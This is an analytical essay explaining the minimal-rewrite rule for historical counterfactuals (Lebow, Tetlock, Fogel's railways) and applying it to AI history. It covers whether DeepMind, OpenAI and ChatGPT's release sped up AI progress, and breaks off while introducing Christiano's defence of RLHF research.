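# Minimal-rewrite counterfactuals about the history and strategy of AI

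## The minimal-rewrite rule and how to apply it

A historical counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if some fact about the past had been different, such as "If Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived his visit to Sarajevo, Europe would not have gone to war in 1914." Its antecedent is the changed fact, here the archduke's survival. Historians, economists and political scientists use such claims to judge how much a person, an invention or a decision mattered. People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) use them too, when they say that a certain company sped up the field, that a product release set off a race, or that a pause in development would end in a sudden jump. They seldom name a method for telling a good counterfactual from a bad one. The minimal-rewrite rule, a method from the study of history and world politics, is to change as little of known history as possible,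 choose a change that could have happened, and then follow the consequences using what historians know about the period.

*What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) explains that to hypothesise that x caused y is to assume the counterfactual that y would not have happened without x, other things being equal. The exception is an overdetermined outcome, which has several sufficient causes and would still have happened if any one of them were removed. *On the Function and Nature of Historical Counterfactuals. Clarifying Confusions* (Virmajoki, 2024) argues that a bare sequence of events explains nothing, because it does not separate causes from things that merely came earlier. For example, a barometer falls before a storm but does not cause it, since pushing the needle down would not bring rain.

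Some historians have nonetheless rejected counterfactuals. E. H. Carr dismissed them as "parlour games", but he also held that Stalin hijacked the Bolshevik Revolution. Lebow points out that this implies socialism would have developed differently without Stalin.

### The rule and its two demands

Lebow traces the rule to the sociologist Max Weber, who argued in 1905 that the more a historian disturbs the values, goals and circumstances in which people acted, the harder it becomes to predict what they would have done. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin made it one of six criteria for judging counterfactuals in their book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). Virmajoki comments on each of the six in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020). In brief:

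- Clarity: specify exactly what changes and which outcome is in question.
- Logical consistency, or cotenability: everything else assumed in the changed history must be consistent with the antecedent and with each other.
- Historical consistency, which is the minimal-rewrite rule: choose antecedents that alter as few well-established historical facts as possible.
- Theoretical consistency: the principles that link antecedent to outcome must fit well-established theory.
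- Statistical consistency: those principles must also fit well-established statistical generalisations.
- Projectability: the same principles should have testable implications that hold up against other observations of the real world.

Virmajoki separates two demands within the minimal-rewrite rule. One is that the antecedent must be plausible given what historians know, which rules out giving Napoleon missiles. To ask how the Cold War would have gone without Ronald Reagan, Lebow suggests supposing that the bullet John Hinckley fired at him lodged a few millimetres closer to a vital organ. That is a better starting point than a complicated story in which Reagan loses the 1980 election.

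The other requirement is that the steps from the antecedent to the outcome fit the historical record. Tetlock and Belkin's example is the claim that the United States would have invaded Cuba if the Soviet Union had not put missiles there. The antecedent is acceptable, but the claim fails because American leaders did not intend to invade and had rejected an invasion as not worth it.

Another reason to keep the story short is that the probability of the outcome is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it, each calculated assuming the earlier ones have happened. Lebow imagines a world in which Mozart lives to sixty-five and founds a style that holds romanticism in check, which restrains nationalism and averts the First World War and the Holocaust. If each step has a 50 percent chance, a five-step story has a probability of about 3 percent, and an eight-step story has a probability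 of less than half a percent.

A counterfactual that changes little can still fail if the change could also remove the conditions its conclusion depends on. Richard Nixon lost the 1960 presidential election very narrowly, so making him president takes only a small rewrite. Suppose someone then argues that Nixon, more hawkish than Kennedy, would have answered the Soviet missiles in Cuba with an air strike. Lebow replies that the same hawkishness might well have led Nixon to send American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs invasion in April 1961. If they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba for Khrushchev to send missiles to.

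### Railways, canals and substitutes

The best-known counterfactual about technology is Robert Fogel's *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Economic historians then commonly treated railways as indispensable to American growth. Fogel asked how much smaller the economy of 1890 would have been without them, and his answer depended on what other transport Americans had or would have had. According to Chicago Booth's *What If Railroads Didn't Change the World?*, he simulated the canals that people would have built without railways. He calculated, according to National Review, that 76 percent of the farmland of 1890 lay within forty miles of a waterway, and nearly all the rest was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas.

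Fogel concluded that railways contributed at most 5 percent of United States gross national product in 1890, a figure that the Minneapolis Fed's *Railroad Redux* calls "decidedly underwhelming". He also calculated that, without railways, the country would have taken until March 31, 1890 to reach the income per head it actually had on January 1.

The estimate is sensitive to assumptions about the canals. Fogel had to suppose how prices and productivity in water transport would have developed without railways, and he based his assumptions on the theory of competitive markets. The economist Thomas Holmes has criticised that choice, as the Minneapolis Fed reports. A 2019 study of county and industry data, summarised by the American think tank ITIF (2020), put the loss from removing railways much higher, at 24.8 percent of output in 1890. The two results differ roughly fivefold even though both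 calculations remove the railways, so agreeing on the antecedent does little to settle the size of the effect.

The philosopher Jon Elster objected to Fogel on different grounds. Fogel had suggested that, without railways, inventors would have developed the internal combustion engine sooner, so that lorries could have served farms far from water. Elster replied that an economy with the knowledge and industry to produce motor vehicles early would almost certainly have produced railways too. Fogel's theory of invention therefore undercut his antecedent, an economy without railways, which is a failure of cotenability. Fogel's argument that railways mattered little rests mostly on canals, which need no early engine, so Lebow overstates the engine's role when he presents it as Fogel's reason. Tetlock and Belkin wrote that Elster had not shown Fogel to be wrong.

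Zhao's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* draws a broader objection from Elster that matters more for technology in general. The objection is that, given what historians know about technical change, nineteenth-century America would soon have developed some functional equivalent of railways if the actual ones had never appeared. On this view, Fogel has no plausible history to describe.

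A substitute is another person, organisation or invention that would have produced much the same result if the actual one had been missing. What-ifs about technology depend on substitutes because inventors share knowledge, tools and customers, and several often work on the same problem at once. The same issue arises in the history of science. In *Darwin Deleted* (2013) the historian Peter Bowler imagined a nineteenth century without Charles Darwin and concluded that theories of evolution would still have emerged, but that natural selection would have had little or no place in them. Robert Richards, another historian of science, thought it likely that some other naturalist, such as Alfred Russel Wallace, would have arrived at a very similar theory. They disagree about what Darwin's contemporaries could and would have done, so evidence about those contemporaries bears on the dispute more directly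 than further evidence about Darwin.

### Measuring the effect as a delay

If a substitute for an event would have turned up eventually, removing the event from history changes when something like it happens more than whether it happens. If the actual event occurred at t0 and the earliest substitute would have come at t1, the delay is t1 minus t0.

In this invented example, Laboratory A publishes a new technique in June 2015. Laboratory B, working on the same problem, would have published an equivalent in March 2017. A's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its work, so here A made the technique available 21 months earlier. If B had been only two months behind, A's impact would have been two months, however famous its paper became.

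Usually nobody knows t1, so giving a range of dates with probabilities is more honest than giving a single date. Suppose B had a 60 percent chance of succeeding in March 2017, a delay of 21 months, and that otherwise the world would have waited for Laboratory C until June 2019, a delay of 48 months. The expected delay is 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 48, or about 32 months.

A delay to one step may not delay everything that depends on it. Suppose a product needs both the technique and a chip that goes on sale in January 2018. If B succeeds in March 2017, the product can still launch in January 2018. If the technique has to wait for C, the product launches 17 months late. The expected delay to the product is 0.4 × 17, or about 7 months, compared with 32 months for the technique itself. So even if A sped up this technique by years, it doesn't follow that A sped up the whole field by years.

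The date t1 also belongs to the changed history, so nobody can simply read it off the actual record. B may have dropped its project when A published, leaving no result from B in the record. Or B may have learned the technique from A and published earlier than it could have alone. Without laboratory A, its researchers might have joined B and brought t1 forward. A substitute can also arrive on time but differ in character, as Bowler thought the theory of evolution would have without Darwin, and a delay measured in months doesn't capture that difference.

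### Objections to the rule

Zhao points out that the rule is ambiguous because it does not specify what should change least. Richards judged Bowler's history against facts about particular naturalists, while Elster judged Fogel's against generalisations about technical change. So two historians could each claim to have made the smaller rewrite and mean different things by it.

Zhao still defends the rule. In a modular causal system, an investigator can learn what one thing does by varying it while holding the rest fixed. Sceptics object that everything in history connects to everything else, but Zhao answers that the connections are denser in some places than in others. The gigantic size of sauropod dinosaurs, for example, came from a long accumulation of causes, including their body shape, their egg-laying and pressure from predators, and nobody can remove the size without disturbing all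 of those. Outcomes that take a large rewrite to remove tend to be entangled in this way, so a historian who follows the rule will tend to avoid them. Zhao offers this as a hypothesis to check case by case. It gives a reason to follow the rule and suggests a way to reduce the ambiguity, which is to prefer the change that disturbs the fewest other things, though a historian still has to judge which change that is.

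Others doubt that plausibility should matter so much. Lebow distinguishes "plausible worlds", which readers can accept as realistic, from "miracle worlds", which they know to be far-fetched or impossible. Franz Ferdinand's survival belongs to a plausible world, since his car stopped in front of the assassin only because the procession had taken a wrong turn. A Cold War without nuclear weapons belongs to a miracle world, because removing the weapons would mean rewriting a century of science and politics. The political scientist John Mueller used this counterfactual to argue that the superpowers would have kept the peace anyway. Lebow defends such exercises as a way to test theories and expose hidden assumptions. He also notes that a plausible change might have altered when nuclear weapons arrived. Similarly, a plausible change could usually delay other technologies with many possible inventors,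 though preventing them altogether would take a miracle.

Virmajoki is more radical, and holds that philosophers have worried far too much about the antecedent, which one can simply stipulate. The idea comes from the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, in which an investigator imagines a surgical intervention that changes one fact and has no separate effect on the outcome. To work out what would have followed had Arthur Eddington not measured the bending of starlight in 1919, one supposes that clouds hid the stars and carries on from there. Asking how the change would most likely have come about replaces the original question with a different one. *Squeezing Water out of Stones* asks whether its author would have eaten bread had there been no oatmeal in the kitchen. If he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either, but there would have been some if his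 children had finished the oatmeal. He recommends supposing only that the oatmeal is gone, without asking why.

Lebow takes the opposite view: "'Surgical' counterfactuals are no more realistic than surgical air strikes." Causes interact, and a change large enough to be interesting will need other changes to bring it about.

Each position suits a different purpose. Someone who wants to know what railways contributed to the economy of 1890 can stipulate that neither railways nor any equivalent existed, and Elster's broader objection does not affect the result. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without a particular inventor or company also has to consider how it disappears, because that affects what takes its place. If a company never starts because its founders failed to raise money, the founders are free to work elsewhere. If the founders never met, the investors' money is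 free as well. A stipulation can deal with this only if it specifies where the people and the money go.

Virmajoki thinks the harder problem is tracing what happens after the change, and he seems right. Every step needs a generalisation about how people or institutions behave. Some are easy to defend, but saying what physics would have looked like without Einstein and Eddington requires several things that reasonable people will disagree about: facts about how widely physicists already held the relevant ideas, principles about how scientists cooperated across borders after the First World War, and a philosophical view about how observation leads scientists to accept a theory.

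### How experts judge near-misses

If tracing depends on generalisations, a person's favourite theory can determine which what-ifs they find believable. Tetlock and Lebow tested this on specialists in foreign policy and international relations, using the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In a survey that Lebow describes, the scholars most attached to general theories, such as nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of plausible what-ifs. When they accepted a change, they were the most likely to add later events that returned history to its actual course.

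Tetlock (1998) found a similar pattern in two studies of experts. In one, experts rejected near-misses that would have undermined their preferred framework for understanding the past. In the other, they accepted near-misses that excused their own failed forecasts, arguing that the predicted event had almost happened. Both tendencies were strongest among experts with a high need for closure and simplicity.

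The form of the question also affects the answer. Tetlock and Lebow asked experts when a peaceful end to the missile crisis became inevitable, and when all more violent endings became impossible. These questions are logically equivalent, but the experts saw substantially more room for a different outcome when they considered the violent endings.

A further experiment used three groups of experts. The first judged how inevitable the crisis was. The second made the same judgements after seeing three junctures at which events might have turned, and the third did so after also seeing three arguments for why each juncture was plausible. The more detail the experts saw, the more contingent they judged the crisis to be.

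The third group was not necessarily the most accurate. Lebow describes the technique as setting one bias against another. Hindsight makes the actual outcome look inevitable, and vivid scenarios make the alternatives look likelier than they are. In a dispute about technology, this means writing down the cases for and against a substitute in equal detail before estimating t1.

### Four questions for any case

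1. What changes, and when? "Nobody founds OpenAI in 2015" is a usable antecedent because it names an event and a date. "Without OpenAI" could mean that the company never existed, or that it closed in some later year, and the two lead to different histories.

2. Could it have happened? A near-miss on the record, such as a vote that almost went the other way or an investor who hesitated, is better evidence than a story made up for the purpose. If the change would take a miracle, the exercise may still show what a technology contributed, but it says little about how history might have gone.

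3. What else must change? This covers whatever was needed to bring the antecedent about, and whatever follows from it on the way to the outcome. Nixon's air strike failed here.

4. What would have filled the gap? The answer should name the likely substitutes, say what they knew at the time and what they had to work with, and give a range of dates for t1. It should also allow for events that pull history back towards its old course. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that a Spanish army landed by the Armada in 1588 could have conquered England, and that England would have thrown off Spanish rule fairly soon afterwards.

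## Would AI have advanced as fast without DeepMind and OpenAI?

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to propose a new AI laboratory. Altman thought the answer to whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI was "almost definitely not". "If it's going to happen anyway," he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation, as the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* show. By December they and several others had founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

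Altman assumed that somebody would build the technology whatever he did, and that nothing else would keep Google from controlling it. If he was right about both, OpenAI had little effect on when AI advanced but a large effect on who controlled it. But if few other organisations would have made the same bets, OpenAI also made AI advance sooner. And if another company would have challenged Google anyway, OpenAI had less effect on who controlled AI than Altman hoped.

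The answer also depends on which event we remove. An investor could have turned DeepMind away in 2010, Altman and Musk could have failed to launch OpenAI in 2015, or OpenAI could have existed but never built large language models.

### If DeepMind had found no money in 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas. Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) tells the company's history through Hassabis, who ran it and its successor, Google DeepMind, until August 2026. Hassabis and Legg looked for money at the Singularity Summit, a conference for believers in advanced AI. According to a *Book Review* of Mallaby's history on the Substack Millicosm, they met Eliezer Yudkowsky there, a writer on the dangers of such AI, and he introduced them to the investor Peter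 Thiel. Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half the company, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026).

Thiel refusing to fund DeepMind would require only a small change to history. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had "no plan B", because nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up so far from having a product. Thiel had actually stopped investing by late 2012.

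But a refusal in 2010 would not have kept Hassabis out of AI for good. In 2012, without DeepMind's help, Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition program that showed how well neural networks could work when trained on graphics chips (GPUs). Companies then competed for people who knew the method. Google paid $44 million to hire Hinton and his students, beating a $10 million bid from DeepMind, Huxiu reports. Within two years Google, Facebook and Musk all wanted to buy DeepMind. If Thiel had said no, Hassabis could plausibly have found another backer by 2013 or gone to work for one of those three. The field would probably have lost some years of work on DeepMind's speciality, reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and perhaps the publicity that followed when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go.

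The larger effect may have come through OpenAI. In Mallaby's telling, Musk described his plan to settle Mars as the most important project in the world, and Hassabis answered that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow him there. Musk then decided he wanted to work on AI too. He tried to buy DeepMind, lost to Google, and a year later backed OpenAI as a rival. Musk and Hassabis met because Thiel had funded them both, so a historian who imagines Thiel refusing to fund DeepMind cannot assume that OpenAI would still have been founded without violating cotenability. Altman might still have sent his email, since it named Google rather than DeepMind and Google had its own research group, Google Brain, but Musk would have had less reason to say yes.

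### If Altman and Musk had not launched OpenAI

OpenAI nearly lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, before it opened. On December 11, 2015, the day of the announcement, Musk was still asking whether Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's who was then at Google, had given "a solid yes". Sutskever had only just done so. Altman had heard that DeepMind would make all the recruits large counteroffers the next day to kill the new lab, and he asked Musk's permission to raise salaries by $100,000 to $200,000. Very little in the real history would have to change for the recruits to accept those counteroffers.

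Removing OpenAI from history also leaves its researchers working on AI. In February 2016 Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, listed what competitors were paying. Facebook had verbally offered one of OpenAI's founding researchers about $1.25 million a year, and DeepMind had offered another founding researcher $250,000. In a July 2017 email that OpenAI (2024) published, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's AI lab 15,000 to 20,000, while OpenAI had 600. He argued that, given enough hardware for the relevant experiments, "history indicates that the right algorithms will be found". If so, Altman was right that the technology would come anyway. In February 2016 Sutskever had put more weight on ideas, which "top people" produce, and less on large clusters. But without OpenAI, many of those people would have been at Google or Facebook, which had large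 clusters.

Altman's other assumption, that Google would have been in control, is fairly plausible for the early years. Facebook and Microsoft were possible rivals. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Google's new chips and AI advances had seemed to be leaving Microsoft behind, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. That gave Microsoft a motive to catch up, but it did so partly by investing in OpenAI. Anthropic, now a leading developer, would not exist in its present form without OpenAI, because seven former OpenAI leaders founded it.

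Altman, however, had wanted a nonprofit that would hold the technology for everyone, not just a competitor to Google. In 2019 OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to raise money for computing. Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, still thought it "probably much more interested" in the risks of advanced AI than the company he guessed would otherwise have been doing similar work. He could be right about that even if OpenAI made no difference to how fast AI advanced.

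### If OpenAI had never scaled up language models

A language model learns to predict text, and scaling means training a bigger model on more data with more computing power. OpenAI scaled its GPT models, releasing GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020. It could easily have done something else. In a June 2017 update for Musk, Sutskever described self-play, in which programs improve by competing with each other, as "a key path to AGI". The main projects he reported were a program that played the video game Dota 2 and a robotic hand. In this counterfactual, OpenAI keeps its money and staff on those projects.

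Google was the obvious substitute for OpenAI. Its researchers invented the transformer, the neural-network design behind the GPT models, and published it in 2017, so the central technique did not depend on OpenAI. Google also had the chips, the data, and products such as translation and search that better language models could improve.

On the other side, Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". According to *Book review*, a review of Mallaby's history, DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Scaling laws are the regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, data and computing power. The Millicosm reviewer agrees that Google and DeepMind built language models but never made them as central as OpenAI did. DeepMind later trained a family of models called Chinchilla,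 which confirmed that more size and more data meant better performance. But Chinchilla appeared in 2022, after GPT-3, so it is poor evidence of what DeepMind would have done without OpenAI's example.

The transformer shows that Google could build large language models, but Mallaby's account gives reason to doubt that it would have hurried. DeepMind was only part of Google, though. Google Brain was a separate laboratory until 2023, and its researchers might have won an argument for larger models. A delay of a year or two to something like GPT-3 therefore seems easier to defend than no delay, and much easier than a ten-year delay, because the transformer was public and many groups could try making it bigger.

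Devoting OpenAI to Dota would change less history than removing the company altogether, but it could delay AI more. Without OpenAI, Sutskever probably stays at Google, where he has the transformer and more than a hundred times as many GPUs. If OpenAI focuses on Dota, he and his colleagues spend those years on games.

### Manheim's quiet timeline

In his essay *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, David Manheim imagines a much larger change. He was answering people who blame Yudkowsky, or effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), for starting the race to build AGI. His alternative history contains several separate departures from the record:

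- Yudkowsky never talks to Hassabis, Altman or Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who wrote about superhuman AI.
- Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell never worry about AI, and nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction.
- DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist.
- During the pandemic ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, licenses its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and others, partly because of pressure from European antitrust regulators.

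In Manheim's story, Google Brain, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories lead the field and treat language models as ordinary business software. The first very large ones appear in 2021. Models don't reach the computing power of GPT-3.5, the original ChatGPT model, until 2025, but those of 2026 are as big as GPT-4, and in 2027 companies build systems at the level of a hypothetical GPT-6. By 2028 the world has mostly caught up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress. Manheim, who says his story is not evidence, concludes that without the founding labs AI would have started later and finished faster, with far less attention to safety.

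Some of the changes follow from others. Removing OpenAI also removes Anthropic, because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. Other changes need their own explanation. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, but Thiel sponsored the summit where they all met, so Hassabis might have reached him anyway. Hinton could have started worrying about AI without Yudkowsky's help. One commenter on the essay said the story may need more than one point of divergence.

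The chipmaking licences are the weakest part of the scenario, because they have little to do with the missing labs and they help to produce the fast ending. If ambitious AI companies increased demand for chips, a world without them should have fewer or worse chips when somebody discovers scaling, which would slow the catch-up. In Manheim's scenario, cryptocurrency and other uses create demand instead, and then the licences let many more manufacturers make advanced chips. Without the licences, a fast ending is still possible, since hardware improves for other reasons, but it is less certain.

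Another commenter expected a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement for them to look much more like the real one. Progress in 2025 might be six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in front and less work on safety. Philosophy students already learned about thinking machines, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event, and writers such as Ray Kurzweil were predicting when computers would overtake people. On this view, when Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, he sped up something that others would have done a little later or a little less well.

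Manheim replied that the commenter was treating technology as predetermined. He asked whether Microsoft's and Facebook's goals would have made language models the focus if those companies had led the field. He noted that solar power languished for a couple of decades without excitement and market pressure. He also thought the commenter was ignoring how much founders matter, and cited the large differences between companies that began with safety in mind and those that did not.

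Part of this disagreement is about what to remove from history. The commenter removed two thinkers and allowed other AI companies to fill the gap, while Manheim removed the three companies too. On the rest of the disagreement, Mallaby's history supports Manheim in one respect, because Hassabis's preference for science over engineering does seem to have shaped what DeepMind tried. It is also evidence against the idea that founders who believe in AGI will be the first to scale, since DeepMind's founders believed in AGI as early as anyone and still underrated language models. Solar power is a weak comparison because companies could already sell better translation and search before anyone set out to build AGI.

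### Published guesses of the speed-up

An earlier round of this argument dates from January 2023, when Oliver Habryka told users of a Berkeley office for people working on AI risk why his organisation, Lightcone, was closing it. In messages later published as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that ideas about AI alignment (making AI do what people intend), effective altruism and the rationality community around Yudkowsky had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought the effect on timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive) was "quite large", though he was uncertain and gave no figure. Several people replied with their own figures, which the table includes along with two guesses from other discussions.

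| Who made the guess | What they removed from history | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Commenter on Manheim's essay | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and any direct replacement | Progress 6 to 12 months behind by 2025 |
| Commenter on Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | People with effective-altruist or similar motives working at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years |
| Commenter replying to Habryka | The alignment movement's influence on the founding of the labs | AGI less than 4 years later, even if that influence had given the field a 10-year head start |
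| Another commenter in that discussion | Not specified beyond "what happened" | About 5 years on average |
| Another commenter in that discussion | Actions by people close to the rationality community | About a 3 percent chance of more than 10 years |

One more participant was surprised to see estimates as low as five years, having assumed that people had 10 to 40 in mind.

These are personal guesses, not estimates derived from a model of AI progress. They also cover different scenarios and outcomes. Removing some of OpenAI's staff is a much smaller change than removing a movement and every company it influenced, because OpenAI would still exist and could hire others. A lag in 2025 also might not delay AGI by as much, because a field that starts late may catch up.

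The commenter who set a limit of four years gave the fullest argument. Video games would still have created demand for powerful graphics chips. As computing became cheaper, more people could have afforded to try large models, and eventually one of them would have persuaded investors to pay for a bigger one. The alternative world would have taken as long as ours only if much of AI's progress had come from ideas that had to arrive one after another. Sutskever's 2017 view of hardware fits this argument, as does another commenter's point that somebody would try today's methods within a decade unless hardware stopped improving.

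Others questioned how much Habryka's community had done. One listed people who would have worked on AI regardless, including Sutskever, Hinton, Hassabis and Yann LeCun, later Facebook's chief AI scientist. Another accepted the claim for Anthropic but doubted it for OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's founders talked at effective-altruist events, but that does not show that OpenAI would not have existed without the community.

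This evidence best fits a speed-up of several months to a few years. For the speed-up to be a decade or more, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and the Chinese companies would all have had to ignore a published technique without DeepMind and OpenAI, even as the cost of trying it kept falling.

### Musk's share and the problem of double counting

Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued Altman, Brockman and the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. At the start of the trial in April 2026, his lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that without Musk "there would be no OpenAI, pure and simple", according to The Next Web's *“They stole a charity.” “He didn’t get his way.”* OpenAI's lawyer answered that Musk had quit, predicting failure, and that his clients had succeeded without Musk. These claims could both be true, since OpenAI may have needed Musk to get started in 2015 but no longer needed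 him by 2018.

Molo's claim has some support. Musk gave about $38 million, and when Brockman's draft announcement mentioned $100 million, Musk insisted on a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever others did not. He also offered to call wavering recruits. It is harder to show that no other donor would have done enough to start a smaller OpenAI.

On May 18, 2026, an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict was based on the statute of limitations, so it did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity, let alone whether OpenAI would have existed without Musk or had sped up AI progress.

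Even if Molo was right, Musk cannot claim sole credit for OpenAI's effect. Suppose a lab brings AI forward by 12 months and needed both its founders to exist. Removing either founder removes the lab, so each has a counterfactual impact of 12 months. Adding these gives 24 months, twice what the lab achieved. Now suppose either founder could have started the lab alone. Removing one changes nothing, so each has an impact of zero, although together they brought AI forward by 12 months.

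The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. A founder's share is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the founders could join one at a time. If the lab needs both founders, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12 months. If either is enough, the first adds 12 months and the second adds nothing. Each founder joins first in one of the two possible orders, so in both cases each gets 6 months, and the shares add up to 12.

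With more people, the shares depend on who could replace whom. Suppose a lab needs one particular funder and at least one of two organisers. The three can join in six orders. In four of them, the funder joins after at least one organiser and so completes the lab, which makes the funder's share 8 of the 12 months. Each organiser completes it in one order and gets 2 months. The ordinary counterfactual impacts are 12 months for the funder and zero for each organiser. Molo's statement implies that Musk was such a funder, but OpenAI's founders might reply that another funder was available, which would reduce his share.

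The Shapley value divides credit, but it can't be used to work out what would have happened if Musk had ignored Altman's email. That still takes an ordinary counterfactual, which considers who would have acted instead, and when. But the ordinary counterfactual impacts of different founders or companies can't be summed to get their combined impact. If Musk backed OpenAI because he had lost DeepMind to Google, then an estimate of DeepMind's effect already includes part of OpenAI's, and adding the two counts that part twice.

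## Did ChatGPT's release, and the safety research behind it, speed up a race?

On November 30, 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot. More than a million people tried it within five days, and Google, whose search business it seemed to threaten, reportedly declared a "code red", as Kahn recounts in *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023). In January 2023 Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $10 billion in OpenAI. In March OpenAI released GPT-4 and, according to the AI Now Institute, Google launched its own chatbot, Bard.

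Some of this was already under way before the release. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was preparing the investment in April 2022, when he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. GeekWire reported the email from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) described the companies as being in "advanced talks" by October 2022, and Fortune (2023) reported that investor documents gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing a deal.

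ChatGPT may still have helped secure Microsoft's investment. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI executive, wrote in her notes that the company's most-cited goal for 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft needed to see that figure to justify investing again, according to court filings that GeekWire examined in January 2026. But documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for the year, far below the target. If Microsoft was serious about the target, a product with millions of users gave it a good reason to invest anyway. Without the release, Microsoft would probably still have invested, though this seems less certain and the amount might have been smaller.

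ChatGPT's effect on Google is harder to judge. The New York Times reported in December 2023 that the big technology companies already had similar systems, but that fear of rogue chatbots and of economic and legal trouble had slowed them down (quoted in New Savanna, 2023). Once ChatGPT was out, those fears mattered less. But Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", as NDTV reported. Pichai has a motive for making Google look close behind, but Bard appeared less than four months after ChatGPT, and Google could hardly have built it from nothing in that time.

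### Three different changes to history

People who blame ChatGPT for a race often treat three different hypotheticals as one: OpenAI releases nothing in November 2022, no company releases a chatbot for years, or nobody develops reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used to train ChatGPT to give answers that people rate highly.

Very little has to change for OpenAI to release nothing that November. The first testers were not sure what to talk to the chatbot about, so OpenAI tried building expert chatbots for professionals instead, but lacked the data to train them. It then released ChatGPT almost as a "Hail Mary", Greg Brockman told Kahn. On OpenAI's podcast (2025), its chief research officer, Mark Chen, recalled that Ilya Sutskever had asked the model ten hard questions and got acceptable answers to perhaps five. The night before the launch, the company was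 still deciding whether to go ahead. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said OpenAI also considered spending two more weeks training a better model. The podcast's host, who was at OpenAI during the launch, remembered that anything that missed a certain date in November tended not to come out until February, though Turley thought OpenAI was more flexible than that. A two-week delay could therefore have grown to two or three months.

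OpenAI's board might have asked for a delay too, if it had known about the release. Two of its members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, found out about ChatGPT from Twitter, according to GeekWire. Another, Shivon Zilis, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*). Altman described the release as a "research preview" of existing technology and said the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

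Had ChatGPT not been released, OpenAI itself was the company most likely to release a similar chatbot. It had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. If it had kept to that plan, the public would have gotten a better chatbot about three and a half months after ChatGPT's actual launch.

Keeping every chatbot off the market for years would take a far larger rewrite. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots, and people were already using ones from a start-up called Character.AI. All of these companies would have had to hold back. The decision to release ChatGPT in November 2022 probably moved events by only a few months. Someone who credits it with everything that has happened in AI since then is comparing the real world with one where no company released a chatbot for years.

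It is also hard to imagine that nobody ever develops RLHF. It could plausibly arrive later, and the delay could affect whether and when OpenAI builds ChatGPT, apart from any effect on the quality of its answers. According to Kahn, a team at OpenAI wanted to improve the company's language models with reinforcement learning, and in early 2022 it chose to build a chatbot because conversation provides constant feedback. Without RLHF, OpenAI loses that original reason for building ChatGPT. To be cotenable, the counterfactual then needs either another reason to build ChatGPT or a later date for it.

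### From ten billion dollars to a few weeks

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he defended that work against the charge that it had hastened dangerous AI by making models more useful and profitable. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". His main critic in the comments was Oliver Habryka, who was closing the Lightcone offices at about the same time.

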